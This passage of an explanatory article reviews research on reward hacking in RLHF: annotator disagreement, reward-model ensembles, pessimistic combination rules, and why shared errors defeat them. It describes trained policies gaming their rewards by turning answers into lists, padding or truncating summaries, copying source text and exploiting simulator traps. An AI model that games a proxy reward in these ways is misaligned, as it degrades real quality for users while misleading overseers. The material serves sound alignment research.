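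Neither check shows that a stable difference is legitimate. Some annotators may mistake a confident tone for accuracy as consistently as others favour brevity. The helpfulness and harmlessness labels differ because the annotators were answering different questions. Whether a stable pattern of judgement belongs in the set of true rewards therefore depends partly on whether the question has a correct answer that annotators could get wrong. Errors that all annotators share produce no disagreement, as when labellers thought the robotic hand was grasping the ball.

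The two mistakes also have different effects. Treating noise as values adds spurious rewards to the set, so almost every proxy change is worse by at least one reward and almost none is worse by all of them. Treating values as noise can produce a fitted reward that all the annotators reject, as in the example of length and accuracy. Even without these mistakes, a set with one reward for each annotator is probably too large for unanimity to be a useful test, because unanimous agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as annotators are added. Hollender and Kraiczy make this point in defence of using a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. The set could instead have one reward for each group of annotators, but someone has to choose how many groups to fit.

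### People who were never asked

A set built from annotators represents only the people who annotated. In the college admissions example, few of the customers who give feedback are low-income students, and recording annotators' names would not add the missing students. If a group makes up 5% of users and a developer recruits 30 users at random as annotators, there is a 21% chance that none of them belong to the group. Recruitment is rarely random, and people who are affected by a system but don't use it may have no chance of being selected.

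A proxy found to be possibly hackable remains so when the missing people are added to the set. But a finding that no change harms any annotator may not hold for the missing people, and a hack that harms every annotator might even benefit someone who was left out.

Each annotator also answers a limited number of questions, so the data give only a region of possible rewards for each person, like the wedge left by two comparisons about clean rooms and quiet hours. A question that nobody was asked leaves the same uncertainty about every person's reward.

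## Does training against a set of reward models reduce hacking in practice?

Developers could build a plausible set from annotators' rewards, from a known limit on the angle between proxy and true reward, or from a posterior over what a designer meant. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, reports that the most common approach is simpler. Developers train several reward models on comparisons from the same source, often changing only the random seed, and treat the spread of this *ensemble*'s scores as a measure of uncertainty. Other methods, such as distributional preference learning, train one model that outputs a spread. The policy then trains on a pessimistic combination, which lowers an answer's reward where the spread is wide.

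This spread captures only some of the uncertainty about the true reward. Members of an ensemble differ because the data are limited and training is partly random. For example, five models fitted to plenty of pooled data from the vote on rooms would all rank the bedroom first, although most residents preferred the attic.

### An adversary that pays to lower the reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several pessimistic rules from one principle. Suppose the reward models give a probability distribution p over the reward r of an answer. An adversary may replace p with another distribution Q that has a lower average, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The answer's *effective reward* is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

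min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The best choice for the adversary multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Substituting this Q into the total gives

effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β). With a mean of 1, a variance of 1 and β = 1, the adversary's distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The average reward falls from 1 to 0, and adding the penalty of 0.5 for changing the distribution gives an effective reward of 0.5. With β = 10 the effective reward is 0.95, because the penalty for a given change is larger. With β = 0.1 it is −4.

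Three older rules follow from this formula. The effective reward approaches the mean of the ensemble's scores as β grows, and the lowest score as β shrinks to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus a multiple of the variance, a rule developers previously used with a hand-tuned multiple. Hahami and colleagues set the multiple to 1/(2β), taking β to be the weight that training puts on staying close to the reference policy. They acknowledge that β in the formula and this training weight have different roles and need not be equal.

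The normal formula can go wrong when the scores aren't normal. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and two score it at −2, so the mean is 1.2. (The numbers are calculated for this example.)

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

In the last row, the normal formula gives a reward far below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this formula as the default for small ensembles, which contain too few scores to estimate the shape of the distribution.

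They also derive an optimistic rule, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which gives 1.5 in the example with mean 1. It comes from a Bayesian argument that treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is "optimal" and averages it over the uncertain reward. They present it as the right rule when robustness is no concern. A policy trained this way would favour answers whose reward is uncertain. That may suit exploration, and *RewardUQ* lists exploration methods that add a bonus for uncertainty, but it would encourage reward hacking.

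The paper reports no training runs, only a plot for an illustrative ensemble of ten. The derivation shows what each rule assumes, but not whether any of them reduces hacking.

### Why the lowest score is not the worst case

The adversary acts on each answer separately, so even its most pessimistic version differs from a policy's worst-case return. In the next example, which is not from the paper, two reward models score three answers.

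| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A program that tosses a coin between X and Y has a return of 2 under both models. If it trains on each output's lowest score, it switches to Z, because that raises its training reward from 1 to 1.5. The switch is a unanimous hack, because the program's return falls from 2 to 1.5 under both models. A method that compares whole policies by their worst-case return would keep the coin toss.

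Pessimism, or training against the lowest score in the set, can reduce the damage from hacking. But that score is itself a single reward function, so the impossibility theorem of Skalse and colleagues still applies to it.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) suggests that training on the lowest score prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the true reward. The example contradicts this, since model 1 could be the true reward. The condition does guarantee that the true return is at least as high as the pessimistic return. A developer can therefore be sure of an improvement if the pessimistic return is above the reference policy's *true* return, but a rise in the pessimistic return alone is not enough.

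### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues tested the older rules in Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the true reward. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different seeds. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

In the first test, the program drew as many as 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. With clean labels, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% with noisy labels. The gold score did not decline under the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty, but with noisy labels it declined under the plain mean, which a single faulty member can raise.

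With reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) removed it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data instead of labels from a gold model, and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but on two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

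Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the starting policy.

| Largest reward models, best-of-n selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five members, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretraining runs | 90% |

The judge was trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. A separate language model not trained on that data also preferred the ensembles' results, but it found more hacking under reinforcement learning than the first judge did.

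Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the answers that no member of the ensemble penalised. They found five.

- Answers from the helpful assistant turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, against roughly half after training.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied much longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
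- Those summaries also left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward model ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy into that region, where all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Ensembles therefore "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, as the paper's subtitle states.

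### Errors that every member shares

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) calculate how much of the problem can be detected from disagreement between reward models. They split each model's error into a part shared by all the models and a part unique to that model. Averaging shrinks only the unique part, which is also the only part that disagreement reflects. The table applies their formulas to five reward models, each with an error variance of 1.

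| Shared part of the error variance | Error variance of the ensemble's mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Half | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All | 1 | 0 |

For a given total error, the ensemble is least accurate when its members agree most. Adding members helps little if they share much of their error. If half the variance is shared, even an unlimited number of members leaves half of one model's error variance. If the errors are also normal, the highest-scoring of 12,500 answers could be overrated by about three times one model's typical error. In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

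They also prove that nobody can find the shared part of the error from the scores alone. Suppose all five reward models score lists one point higher than plain text. Lists may be one point better, or all five models may be wrong by the same amount. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is anything calculated from them, including every pessimistic combination. If the models agree exactly, their variance is zero and the adversary of Hahami and colleagues can't lower the reward.

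A worst-case guarantee for a set of rewards assumes that the set contains the true reward, a premise called *coverage*. Training on the lowest score can rely on a slightly weaker premise, that for each answer at least one member doesn't overestimate the reward. An error shared by every member breaks both premises without increasing the disagreement that should warn developers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), for example, uses the lowest reward over an ensemble and treats each member as an independent estimate of the true reward, an assumption that shared errors violate.

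Other recent experiments fit this explanation. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined judgements of several evaluator models. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first. With further training it fell while the combined reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator. Afrin and Shihab compared every subset of five reward models on the same kind of problem. The full ensemble chose correct answers slightly more often than single models did, by 2.8 percentage points, and overstated the quality of its choices less. No pessimistic or weighted rule chose better answers than the plain mean. (The program that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so differences in accuracy were hard to detect.)

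*RewardUQ* found that the underlying model's size and starting point mattered most for the quality of uncertainty estimates, and that most earlier work would have done better starting from models already tuned to score answers. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that pessimism about the policy, meaning keeping it close to its reference during training on fixed data, can amplify hacking when training later continues on new answers.

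### Discounting by disagreement between annotators

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, adds a second source of uncertainty. The method divides an action's estimated value μ by a number that grows with the disagreement between five value estimates, σ_m, and between three annotators, σ_h. With the settings used in the experiments, the score is

μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h).

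For example, an action with an estimated value of 4 scores 4 if everybody agrees and 1 if σ_h is 3. But an action with an estimated value of −4 rises to −1 under the same disagreement, so the method penalises uncertainty only when values are positive.

The abstract reports a reduction in reward hacking of up to 93.6% "across discrete decision-making and continuous control benchmarks". That figure comes from a simulated ten-by-ten grid with three trap squares, which give an observed reward but count against the true objective. In the last 100 episodes, a standard learning program entered traps 4,289.5 times on average, and Singha's program did so 274 times. Another table gives only 10 visits for the same method, grid size and number of episodes, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Singha's program had a mean reward of 1.23, although reaching the goal earned 10, so it may often have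 avoided the traps without reaching the goal. The paper calls the low reward intentional.

In Singha's tests with simulated walking robots, the method's return on one robot stayed near 110, the level of a separately trained policy with a stable walk. Standard methods reached about 350. Singha interprets the higher return as exploitation of the simulator, but did not count hacks in these tests.

The annotators were also simulated, and one was designed to give highly variable rewards to the traps, so the disagreement occurred where the hacks were. Singha explicitly assumes that the proxy's error is larger where uncertainty is larger. The method might fail on a trap that all three annotators rated equally highly, if the value estimates also agreed.

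### How could developers test coverage?

*RewardUQ* gives each answer an interval of possible rewards and calls a prediction confident when the intervals of two answers don't overlap. The share of held-out comparisons where the prediction is confident but wrong is an obvious first measure of how often the intervals are misleading. But a low share, like a low average error on held-out answers, is weak evidence that the intervals will be reliable on the answers a policy produces after optimisation.

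Formal guarantees about a reward model's uncertainty can also fail under optimisation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one reward model to output quantiles, and uses a calibration set to make its intervals wide enough to contain, say, 90% of the recorded rewards. The interval for a new answer then contains its recorded reward with at least 90% probability, provided that the answer is exchangeable with the calibration data, which means roughly that it comes from the same source. Training breaks this condition by moving the policy towards unusual, high-scoring answers. Even when the condition holds, the recorded reward may share the annotators' errors, and optimisation may find the remaining 10% of answers, whose rewards fall outside their intervals. Pan and colleagues still report better calibration and less hacking than standard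 GRPO on three preference datasets.

A more direct test, which is not from these papers, would use the policy's own answers.

1. At several points during training, draw answers from the current policy and from the reference policy to the same prompts.
2. Keep the pairs in which every reward model scores the current policy's answer higher.
3. Ask people who did not supply the training data to compare those pairs, with enough time to check the facts.
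4. Repeat some questions, to measure how often these people contradict themselves.

If raters prefer the reference answer more often than their own inconsistency explains, the true reward, as they judge it, is neither in the ensemble nor a non-negative combination of its members. If raters never contradict the ensemble in 300 pairs, the rate of contradictions is below 1% with 95% confidence, but that bound applies only to that stage of training. Pairs that differ in one feature, such as list formatting, would test for hacks that developers already know about.

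The judges in this test may have errors too. If there is only one outside measure of quality, or *anchor*, its noise can't be distinguished from an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab therefore use two anchors and calculate the covariance between the reward models' errors relative to one anchor and their errors relative to the other. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the reward models, they cancel out and leave the reward models' true error variance, including the shared part.

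A test of this bound on GSM8K used the answer key as one anchor and a separate reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical variance estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the bound was valid but useless. The paper calculates that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs. Without an answer key, even finding two suitable anchors is hard. When two reward models from different families, neither part of the ensemble, ranked answers to open-ended prompts, their rankings had a correlation of −0.21.
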